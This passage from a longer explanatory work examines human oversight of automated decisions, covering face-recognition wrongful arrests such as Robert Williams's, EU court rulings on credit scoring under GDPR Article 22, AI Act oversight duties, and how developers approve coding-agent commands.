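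An agency could test whether its overrides help. Staff could record their own estimate of the risk before they see the score, and a reason for each override. The agency could then compare overrides by race, official and reason. It could also withhold the score in a random share of cases, as the Colorado trial did, and follow every family through hospital records. Courts have no equivalent records for people in jail, so they would have to compare lenient and strict judges who receive similar cases.

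## Face recognition and wrongful arrests

A face-recognition match may pass through half a dozen people before anyone acts on it, and the last of them may take it for an established fact, whereas an official who receives a risk score knows that it is a prediction. In the best-documented American case, several people approved a match before officers arrested the wrong man, though their only evidence was one poor picture.

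### From a camera still to an arrest

When police search for an unknown suspect, the steps usually run like this:

1. A detective takes a still from a security camera, known as the *probe image*.
2. Software converts the face into a numerical code and compares it with the codes of photographs in a database, such as driving-licence photos or mugshots.
3. The software returns a list of candidates, ranked by a similarity score.
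4. An examiner compares the faces by eye and picks one candidate or none.
5. The detective receives that person's name as an "investigative lead".
6. The detective shows a witness a *photo line-up*, which mixes the suspect's photo with photos of other people, called fillers.
7. If the witness picks the suspect, the detective asks a magistrate for a warrant, and officers make the arrest.

The similarity score measures how alike two pictures look, not the probability that they show the same person. In a lawsuit over a 2023 arrest in Reno, Nevada, a former casino guard declared that he had received up to a dozen false alerts a day with similarity scores of 100%, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. He thought that about half of all alerts were false, while the casino's security director put the figure at around 10%.

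### Why a large search finds lookalikes

Let q be the false-match rate, the probability that the software matches photographs of two different people, and let N be the number of photographs in the database. A search then produces about qN false matches on average. With a rate of one in a million and ten million photographs, that is

qN = 0.000001 × 10,000,000 = 10.

An error rate that sounds negligible for one comparison therefore produces ten false matches per search. Doubling the size of the database doubles that number.

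The culprit may not be in the database, in which case every match is wrong. Suppose he is there in 70% of searches, and the software finds him in 90% of those. An average search then yields 0.63 correct matches and 10 false ones, so the positive predictive value is 0.63/10.63, or about 6%. Detroit's former police chief, James Craig, similarly guessed that the technology would misidentify people 96% of the time if used by itself.

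A stricter threshold raises the share of matches that are correct. If it cuts the false-match rate to one in 100 million but finds only 40% of the culprits who are in the database, an average search yields 0.28 correct matches and 0.1 false ones, so about 74% of matches are right. However, most searches return nothing. Some police systems instead return long lists. The Michigan State Police system returned either 243 photos or none from each of its two main algorithms, so nearly everyone on a list was bound to be the wrong person.

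The examiner has to pick the culprit out of that list, if he is on it. This is harder than comparing two random faces, because the software has already removed everyone who looks clearly different.

Police images also differ from those in most accuracy tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition algorithms from many companies. In 2017 it found them far more accurate at places like airport boarding gates, where people face the camera in good light, than at sporting events. Its 2019 report on demographic differences left out surveillance video. The report found that even on good photographs, false positives could be 100 times as common for people from some countries as for others, with the highest rates among West and East African and East Asian people. The American Civil Liberties Union chose these results for its *First Amended Complaint* (2023)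 in a lawsuit, so the selection favours its client. Newer algorithms are more accurate on clear photographs, but they can't restore detail that a dark, angled still didn't capture.

### Why the witness's agreement adds little

A line-up is meant to be a second, independent check on a suspect. If police find him through his number plate, he has no particular reason to look like the culprit if he is innocent, so a witness who picks him out adds real evidence. If police find him through face recognition, he is in the line-up because he looks like the culprit, and a witness may pick him for that same resemblance even if he is innocent.

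Suppose, with made-up figures, that 100 leads include 20 guilty people and 80 innocent ones, and that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. They would then pick 12 of the 20 guilty suspects. The number of innocent suspects they pick would depend on how closely those suspects resemble the culprit.

| Check on the 100 leads | Guilty people it points to | Innocent people it points to | Share who are guilty |
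|---|---|---|---|
| Line-up, if innocent suspects look no more like the culprit than the fillers do | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Line-up, if innocent suspects are close lookalikes | 12 | 40 | 23% |
| Phone records that place the suspect at the scene | 16 | 1 | 94% |

When face recognition returns lookalikes, a witness picking the suspect from a line-up barely raises the probability of guilt above the detective's initial 20%. A detective who treats the line-up as independent of the face match will think the suspect is probably guilty. Phone records are much stronger evidence because an innocent man's resemblance to the culprit doesn't affect where his phone was.

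Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, attribute the wrongful arrests of at least seven people to line-ups of this kind. In other cases, they write, the only confirmation was an officer's comparison of the two photos, which has the same weakness.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

On 2 October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Cameras filmed him from above and did not show his face clearly, but a salesperson had talked to him for about 25 seconds. The account below comes from the complaint, which gives Williams's side, and from sworn testimony in ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2024).

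The investigation made no progress for five months. In March 2019 a detective sent stills to the department's crime analysts, who forwarded them to the state police. Coulson, an examiner there, cropped one still and ran the search. Algorithms made by Rank One and NEC each returned 243 photos. A search of an FBI database returned none, and she did not ask why.

An expired driving-licence photo of Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb, was ninth on the Rank One list, but he was not on the NEC list. Coulson knew this but did not act on it, and no protocol required her to. Biometric Update argues that in NIST's tests only relatively inaccurate algorithms give results very different from the best ones. If so, the different results for Williams should have been a warning that one algorithm was weak or the picture was too poor to use.

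Coulson compared faces feature by feature and chose Williams. In her testimony she listed more than a dozen similarities, including the tip of his nose, his lips and the position of his ears. But a search for similar faces tends to find such similarities in innocent people too. The software had ranked Williams's photo ninth, and Coulson chose it over the eight ranked higher, so his lawyers' statement that "the computer got it wrong" is only partly true.

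Coulson sent her lead report, without the two lists, to a colleague for review, and the colleague agreed with it. European Union law requires two people to verify some face matches, but a second reviewer can't catch many mistakes if she sees only the candidate the first reviewer chose.

The report sent to Detroit warned in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and not probable cause to arrest. Nobody in Detroit asked Coulson about it. Donald Bussa, the detective who took over in May, put Williams's current licence photo in a line-up of six. Shinola did not want its employees to appear in court, so Bussa showed the photos to Katherine Johnston, a security contractor for the company who had seen the thief only on video. She picked Williams. According to the complaint, another detective had already told her about the face-recognition match, and she held a still from the video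 while she compared the photos, with Bussa standing a few feet away.

| Person | What they had | What they lacked or did not check |
|---|---|---|
| State police examiner | The still, both candidate lists, the scores | Whether the licence photo was current; why NEC's list left Williams out |
| State police reviewer | The lead report | Both candidate lists |
| Detective | The video, the lead report, Williams's newer photo | The score and the other candidates; where Williams was that day |
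| Security contractor | The video, a still, news of the match | Any sight of the thief in person |
| Magistrate | A request that mentioned a "hit" and a line-up identification | The video; the fact that the contractor was not an eyewitness |

Bussa wrote the warrant request on the day of the line-up. No supervisor from his chain of command was in the office, so a sergeant from the timekeeping unit signed it. The prosecutor's office approved it in August, and a magistrate issued the warrant.

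By then the examiner, her reviewer, the contractor, the sergeant, the prosecutor's office and the magistrate had all let the case proceed. The first three had compared faces using the same poor footage, and the others relied on Bussa's account. Police also had a number plate from other thefts that Bussa thought the same man had committed, and the plate had no connection to Williams. If they had asked Williams where he was at the time, they would have learned that he was driving home from work outside Detroit.

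Officers arrested him in his driveway in January 2020, in front of his wife and two small daughters. They held him for about 30 hours. He held the still next to his face when an officer showed it to him, and the officers realised he was not the man in the picture. They said they had no authority to release him. He got out on bond about eight hours later, and prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest.

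Craig later called the detective's work "clearly sloppy". It was, but Detroit had no face-recognition policy when it requested the search, and the complaint says the department never trained Bussa to assess such a lead. In September 2019, more than three months before the arrest, the department barred the use of face recognition in non-violent theft cases, but nobody withdrew the warrant.

### What the 2024 settlement changed

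Detroit settled in June 2024 without admitting liability. It paid Williams $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported. It also adopted new rules, which a federal court can enforce for four years. The full text accompanies the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). The main provisions answer particular failures in the case:

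- Police may search only in cases of serious violence, robbery or first-degree home invasion, so they could not have run the search for the watch thief.
- A lead and a line-up together are not enough for an arrest. Officers need additional, independent and reliable evidence.
- They also need such evidence before they hold a photo line-up. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and nobody may mention face recognition to her.
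- The officer who runs the line-up must not know which photo shows the suspect, and shows the photos one at a time.
- Two examiners and a supervisor sign each lead, and two commanding officers must approve an arrest based on it.
- The lead report must describe flaws in the probe image, give the date of the matching photo and list other photos of the same person in the database.

The department also agreed to audit its cases back to 2017 and notify prosecutors of any arrests that lacked independent evidence.

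The last item in the list would have exposed the expired licence photo. But the new form has no space for the candidate's rank or score, so a detective could still receive the ninth name on a list without knowing its rank. Officers must also avoid fillers who look almost identical to the suspect, which makes it easier for a witness to recognise a guilty suspect but can leave an innocent lookalike as the closest match in the line-up. The line-up therefore remains a weak check, and the main protection is the other evidence that officers must find.

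### Known cases and police practice

Yu and Wessler name 14 people whom American police wrongfully arrested after false matches, three of them in Detroit. Most of the known victims are Black. In September 2026 Clare Garvie of the Policing Project put the number at 16 or more, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?*

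The true number is probably higher. Kimberlee Williams, one of the 14, spent six months in jail after her arrest in 2021, but her case was added to the public list only about five years later. Biometric Update reported that The Washington Post obtained records of more than 1,000 investigations from departments in 15 states and found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants they had used the software. A defendant who takes a plea deal without knowing about a false match will never be counted. No one knows how many arrests follow correct matches either, so the 16 cases can't be used to calculate an error rate.

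The Post's next investigation, in January 2025, looked at what police do after a match. According to Fortune (2025), it found that 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people identified by face recognition without any other evidence. In most cases, police had not checked basic facts such as alibis. Best of AI's *Arrested by AI* (2025) says the Post reviewed 23 departments. Fifteen of 23 is a high proportion, but departments whose records journalists can examine may not be typical.

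Kimberlee Williams's case shows how people can lose track of where a face recognition match came from as it passes between offices, much as they can with a misread word in an archive. Somebody had withdrawn money from bank branches in three Maryland counties. A bank investigator sent a picture to an email list of police and private investigators, and a member ran a search and replied with the name of Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. The bank investigator told police in the first county that the name came from face recognition, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties learned only that the bank had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case.

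In the case of Angela Lipps, two police departments responded differently to the same face recognition output. In spring 2025 a woman used fake identity cards to take money from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. West Fargo police ran the photo on one of the cards through Clearview AI's software, which pointed to Lipps, in Tennessee. According to her lawsuit, West Fargo declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match, but a Fargo detective obtained a warrant. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that Fargo's then police chief said his detectives had wrongly assumed the bank's surveillance photos had also gone through the software. The mistake mattered because a fake card can show anyone's face, so even a correct match to its photo would not have identified the woman who used it.

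Marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025, and she spent nearly six months in custody, part of that time also for unrelated probation violations. Prosecutors dropped the charges after her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee. Fargo police could have looked for such records before they asked for the warrant.

### Is it enough to call a match a lead?

The case for face recognition is that police often have a picture of a culprit but no name. In the made-up example, 100 leads include 20 guilty people whom detectives might never have found otherwise. If detectives quietly rule out the other 80 by checking where they were, the search does a lot of good and little harm. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* blames police practice. West Fargo police had the same false match and did not seek Lipps's arrest, which supports this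 view.

Police can't tell how often face recognition leads are right by counting solved cases unless they also count the wrong leads. Detroit's new rules require an annual count of investigations in which the technology helped, but not of leads that were false.

The rule that a match is only a lead has a poor record on its own of preventing wrongful arrests, though police departments usually cite it in answer to critics. Robert Williams's lead report included that warning. West Fargo and the state of North Dakota had policies against relying exclusively on a match, according to Lipps's complaint. The police in Florence, Kentucky, also had a leads-only policy when one of their detectives had Alain Vizcay Osorio arrested for cheque fraud in 2024, according to his lawsuit. Prosecutors dropped that case after he showed he had not been at the bank.

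Some of these officers may have broken the rule. But the rule also has a gap, because it forbids an arrest based on a match alone but doesn't specify what else is needed. A detective can add a line-up, or his own opinion that the two faces look alike, and believe that he has complied. Requiring independent evidence closes the gap if the requirement excludes anything that depends on the suspect's appearance in the same pictures. Some guilty people will then go free when police find nothing else. With the figures in the table, though, police who made arrests based on a lead and a line-up would arrest 40 innocent people to catch 12 guilty ones.

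Indiana has a similar protection in state law, and more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use of the technology. Elsewhere the limits depend largely on the courts, which have ruled differently on such arrests. In 2025 a judge dismissed a suit against the Detroit officer responsible for the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant at the time (Insurance Journal, *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest*, 2025). In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Osorio's suit against the detective proceed and denied the detective immunity at this stage. He held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

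That wording leaves open whether a line-up counts as corroboration if the suspect was included only because of the match. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* attributes every known wrongful arrest of this kind in Detroit, including Woodruff's, to such line-ups. If courts accept them as corroboration, a detective can meet the Kentucky standard with the same kind of evidence that put Robert Williams in jail.

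## Credit scores and the law on automated decisions

In the Williams case, the examiner could say that the detective made the decision, and the detective could say that he had relied on the examiner. Credit scoring can lead to the same dispute between two companies. A credit agency estimates the probability that a person will repay a loan, and a bank uses this score to accept or refuse her. Each company can deny responsibility, the agency because it does not lend money and the bank because it did not calculate the score. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on whether the score itself can be the decision.

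### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a German company that sells banks and other businesses information on how likely people are to pay. According to the CJEU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

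OQ complained to the data-protection authority of the state of Hesse, which sided with SCHUFA. She then went to court in Wiesbaden, and the court asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

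The CJEU split the article into three conditions and found that SCHUFA's score met all of them:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's computers produced the score automatically.
3. It must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, too low a score led to refusal in almost all cases.

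The bank employee's role matters only to the third condition. It doesn't affect the second, because the judges looked at how the score was produced, not at how the bank reached its answer. A bank therefore can't take the score outside Article 22 by having her sign each refusal unless her work makes the score less decisive.

The judges also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If the bank alone counted as making the decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The bank might owe her one, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had weighted her data, so each company would have had good reason to send her to the other. The data-protection lawyer Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, as well as the lender, must now comply with Article 22.

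The solution doesn't fit the agency well in some respects. SCHUFA's contracts are with banks, so the contract exception suits it less well than it suits a lender. The Wiesbaden court also had serious doubts about the legal exception, because the German statute on scoring regulates the use of a score but not its creation. If an applicant asks SCHUFA for human intervention, an employee can correct the score but can't grant the loan.

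### When a lender "draws strongly" on a score

The ruling applies where the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Following the score in "almost all cases" is enough, but the court did not specify how much less would suffice. Counting how often the lender follows the score can also mislead, as it can with judges. A lender that refuses 98% of applicants with low scores might have refused most of them anyway because of their incomes.

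A better test of how much a bank relies on credit scores is to compare refusal rates for applicants just below and just above its cut-off, who differ very little in other ways. If a bank refuses 98% of applicants just below the cut-off and 20% of those just above it, the score determines most of these outcomes. If a second bank refuses 60% just below and 55% just above, its decisions depend mostly on other information.

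If SCHUFA sold the same score to both banks, it would be making an automated decision about the first bank's applicants but probably not about the second's. The banks hold the figures that would show the difference, so a credit agency has to ask its customers how they use the score to know its own legal position.

### What the company must explain

The next major case concerned the explanation of an automated decision. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract, according to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The operator had relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her indicated very good credit, which did little to explain the refusal.

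An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought that CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert thought the agency should also give her a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU, by contrast, held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation, and that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as one. Even if the model is complex, the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. One suitable method is to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

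Here is how that might work with an invented score. Everyone starts with 500 points, gains 5 for each year at the current address and loses 40 for each unpaid bill on file. The pass mark is 500. An applicant with two years at her address and one unpaid bill scores

500 + (2 × 5) − 40 = 470.

Without the bill, she would have scored 510 and passed. She would also have passed, with exactly 500, after eight years at the same address. If the company mentioned only the address, she would not know to check whether the bill is really hers and would have nothing to contest. An explanation of this kind should therefore cover every item that could have reversed the result by itself, especially those that might be wrong.

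Dun & Bradstreet argued that its trade secrets limited what it had to disclose. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must show the protected information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The CJEU also ruled out national rules that normally refuse access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Disclosure to the authority or court also lets someone outside the company check the explanation against the real model, which CK could hardly have done herself.

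### What counts as human involvement

If a bank's employee does more than pass on the score, the bank's own refusal may fall outside Article 22. According to 2017 guidelines from European data-protection authorities, revised in 2018, the employee's review must be more than a token gesture. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the score without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

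A loan officer who confirms 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. She may have full authority to approve a loan, but she can't read many bank statements in that time. To judge whether her review is meaningful, a regulator would need to know more than her override rate, including what she can see, how long she spends on each case and what happens to her if she disagrees.

In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had cut off from its app over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. California's 2026 law on firing decisions made by AI alone raises the same difficulty, because somebody has to establish whether a manager who clicks "confirm" has made a decision herself.

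Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the result. The Act also reverses the previous default by generally allowing companies to make significant decisions automatically if they inform those affected, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

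The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that they would abandon the general ban on automated decisions and make such decisions easier. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, an early compromise text among the member states dropped the redesign. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, in The Brussels Times, does not list Article 22 among the main changes. The European Parliament must agree its own position before talks can start, so the present article remains in force for now.

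### Reasons for every refusal

American credit law applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that refuses an application must send an *adverse-action notice*, generally within 30 days. The notice must give the specific main reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender can't simply write that she failed to reach the required score.

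If the refusal draws on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report, disclose the score it used and the main factors that lowered it, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. The notice must also state that the agency did not make the decision, whereas the CJEU held that SCHUFA's scoring is itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on the score.

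| | EU (GDPR) | United Kingdom | United States (credit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the rules apply | Solely automated decisions with significant effects, including a score that a lender draws strongly on | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Any refusal of credit |
| Starting point | Ban with three exceptions | Permission with safeguards, stricter for sensitive data | Permission |
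| What the applicant learns | How the company used her data to reach the result | Information about the decision | Specific reasons, the score and its main factors |
| Right to human intervention | Under the contract and consent exceptions, and in the safeguards of an authorising law | Yes | No general right |

The American rule is easier to enforce because an applicant can demand reasons without first finding out what happened inside the bank. The bank also gains nothing under this rule by adding a token reviewer. But receiving reasons doesn't entitle the applicant to a second decision. If the notice correctly lists "too many recent credit applications" as a reason, she can't dispute that fact or its weight in the model.

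### The AI Act's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, except those used to detect financial fraud. Article 14 deals with human oversight, and its text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

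1. **Understand and monitor the system.** A loan officer should know, for example, that the developer had little data on applicants under 21, and should be able to notice when scores start to look odd.
2. **Remain aware of automation bias.** The Act names this tendency explicitly, particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations.
3. **Interpret the output correctly.** The officer needs to know whether a score of 62 means a 62% chance of repayment or a rank above 62% of applicants.
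4. **Disregard the output.** She must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to override or reverse its result.
5. **Intervene or stop the system.** A stop button or similar procedure must bring it to a halt in a safe state.

These duties concern what the overseer is able to do, and they don't set a share of errors that she must catch. A developer might meet the second duty by providing training material about automation bias, but a person who knows about the bias can still show it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands the system's limits well enough, and that tests of compliance will be complex.

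Whether an officer uses the power to disregard the output also depends on how much effort that takes. If accepting the output takes one click but overriding it takes a written justification and a supervisor's signature, the officer has the power that Article 14 requires but a strong incentive not to use it.

Article 14 is stricter about *remote biometric identification*, or recognising people at a distance, such as from camera footage. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. Suppose each examiner, working alone, confirms 30% of false matches. Both would confirm 9% of them if they judged independently, but 24% if the second saw the first's answer and accepted it 80% of the time. In the Williams case, the second reviewer saw only the examiner's choice.

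The double check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A country could therefore waive it for the police, whose mistakes can put people in jail.

### The developer's duties and the deployer's

The AI Act calls the developer the "provider". The provider's duties mostly concern what it builds and the instructions it supplies, while the deployer's duties concern daily use. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists most of the duties in the right-hand column.

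| Matter | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Builds in the necessary tools and identifies measures for the deployer to take | Assigns competent, trained people with authority and support |
| Data | Manages the quality of training data | Ensures that input data under its control are relevant and representative |
| Faults | Corrects a system that breaches the rules | Monitors use, reports risks and serious incidents, and suspends a system that may be dangerous |
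| Records | Makes the system log events automatically | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| People affected | Supplies the information the deployer needs | Tells them that it uses the system, and explains certain decisions |

A deployer can't meet its own obligations just by buying a good product. A bank that gives an officer 72 seconds per case has chosen that pace itself, whatever the developer's manual recommends. Even the best-trained officer can't interpret a score if the developer hasn't explained what it measures. The law makes one concession to banks, which fulfil the general monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial-services law.

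Police who search recorded footage for a suspect have further duties. Within 48 hours, they must request authorisation from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to review by a court. They don't need it for the first identification of a potential suspect based on verifiable facts linked to the offence. The search that led to Williams might fall under this exception. Police also may not rely solely on the system's output for a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. The word "solely" gives this rule the same weakness as the American leads-only rule, because a detective can add a line-up that depends on the same resemblance.

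The last row of the table includes a right to an explanation under Article 86, set out on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects someone who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without it.

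Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it may have limited practical effect beside the GDPR's equivalent right. But Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it can cover a decision in which a loan officer actually weighs the score against other evidence. Under the GDPR, the officer's involvement could remove the applicant's right to an explanation of the decision.

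Credit agencies don't fit this division well either. SCHUFA builds and runs its model, and the bank receives only the result. If SCHUFA were the only deployer, the bank's refusal would not be a decision "taken by the deployer", and the gap from OQ's case could reopen. Courts could close it by treating the bank as a deployer too, or by treating the score itself as the decision, as in OQ's case.

Nobody can rely on these provisions yet. They were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 to credit scoring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as law enforcement and the courts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that amendments published in July 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Council's position of October 2026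 concerns other laws and doesn't change these dates.

The July amendments also softened a duty that already applied. Developers and deployers previously had to ensure, as best they could, that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. Deployers of high-risk systems will still have to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training.

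### Green's argument against oversight policies

All these rules assume that a suitable person with the right powers will protect the people affected. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argues, in outline:

1. Governments permit risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
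2. People are mostly unable to do what the condition requires. They follow wrong outputs, override right ones and can't reliably tell the two apart.
3. The overseer nevertheless reassures officials and the public, so agencies can adopt faulty tools that they would otherwise have had to justify or abandon.
4. When a tool does harm, the agency and the developer can blame the person who had the final say.
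5. Oversight policies therefore protect the tools, and those who chose them, better than they protect the public.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and the evidence for it differs between tools. Allegheny's screeners caught many scores that were too low, and Colorado's child-protection teams seem to have made better choices with a score than without one. The reassurance in the third premise is partly justified where reviewers do catch errors. Experiments on reviewers give more systematic evidence of when they catch them.

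Poor review of an algorithm's decisions can be better than none, yet an agency may still make more errors than it would have without the algorithm. Suppose an algorithm wrongly refuses a benefit to 60 of 1,000 applicants, and reviewers reverse 15 of those refusals. Required review has helped 15 people, but 45 are still wrongly refused. If officials working without the algorithm would have wrongly refused only 35, adopting it has led to 10 more errors, and the promise of review may have persuaded the agency to adopt it. Green's argument depends on this second comparison, between using the algorithm with review and not adopting it.

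The third premise is the hardest to test, since nobody can observe which tools a government would have rejected if it couldn't promise oversight. The cases do show agencies using that promise to answer critics. Allegheny County said that staff can override the score, and police departments say that a match is only a lead.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the shift of blame in the fourth premise. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish describes how a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the technology and its makers, although the operator had little control over what went wrong.

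One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light led the operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators.

An operator in a moral crumple zone takes the blame for errors she had no fair chance to prevent, so whether the term fits depends on whether she had the information, time and authority to act. The loan officer with 72 seconds per case is in a similar position. If she confirms a refusal based on somebody else's debt, the bank's records will show her name beside the decision. The detective in the Williams case fits less well, because he had months to ask where Williams had been and didn't.

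The same reasoning helps to divide responsibility for a wrong refusal. The agency should answer for attaching a debt to the wrong person and for the weights in its model. The bank's management should answer for the cut-off and the officer's workload. The officer should answer if she had proof of the mistake in front of her and ignored it. The SCHUFA ruling moves the law partly in this direction, because it places duties on the company that calculated the score even though a person at the bank made the final decision.

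### Proof before use and records for an appeal

Green proposes moving from human oversight to institutional oversight, which would have two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this case and have to approve it before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

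A lender could produce such evidence from its old loans. It would take 100 loans that borrowers repaid, add a false debt to each file so that the score falls below the cut-off, and mix them with 100 low-scoring loans that ended in default. The officers would review all 200 as part of their ordinary work. If they approve 70 of the repaid loans and 10 of the defaulted ones, the review is worth having. If they approve 25 and 20, they can barely tell the two groups apart, and their review gives applicants little protection.

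Testing officers on old loans, whose outcomes are known, avoids the problem that nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. But the test covers only the kind of error the lender planted. Officers who are good at spotting a stranger's debt may still miss a model that undervalues income from self-employment. The lender would also have to repeat the test after launch, when officers have got used to the score. Public approval has a drawback too, since it can delay a good tool as easily as a bad one.

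Even the best review will miss some wrong decisions, so the people affected need a way to appeal. An appeal requires a record of the data the model received, the model's version, the score, the cut-off, what the reviewer saw and the reviewer's reasons. Ideally, whoever hears the appeal should judge the application before seeing the score, because the first error may otherwise influence the second decision.

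The record also has to last long enough for people to dispute the decision. SCHUFA told the CJEU that it had already erased the score OQ was disputing. Robert Williams was arrested ten months after the search, by which time the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would have expired, although the Act also requires police to document each such search in the case file. The GDPR prohibits companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary. A deployer can meet both requirements by keeping records for as long as people can appeal, and keeping the record of any disputed decision until the dispute is over.

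## Software agents: approving actions and reviewing code

A *coding agent* is a program that uses a language model to carry out programming tasks. A developer describes what she wants, and the agent reads the existing code, edits files and runs commands with little further instruction. Like the loan officer with 72 seconds per refusal, she is responsible for work that arrives faster than she can examine it. People review actions that need permission before the agent takes them, and they review the code change when it is finished.

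### A prompt and a pull request

Suppose the company that received the smudged invoice asks an agent to fix its accounting program, which puts some due dates in the wrong month. The work might go like this:

1. The agent reads the code and proposes a plan.
2. It edits two files.
3. It asks to run a command that empties and rebuilds the test database. The developer can allow or refuse it.
4. The tests pass, and the agent submits its edits as a *pull request*, a proposal to add changes to the main version of the program.
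5. A second developer reads the pull request and asks for corrections or approves it. Somebody then *merges* it into the main version.

At step 3, the developer sees a command, perhaps with a short explanation from the agent. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, about the company's coding agent, describes a choice between approving an action once and approving that type of action for the rest of the session. Once approved, the command takes effect immediately, and the screen may not show what she most needs to know, such as whether the settings point to the test database or the live accounts. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, calls this kind of approval "a checkpoint, not a comprehension requirement", because a person can approve a command without understanding it.

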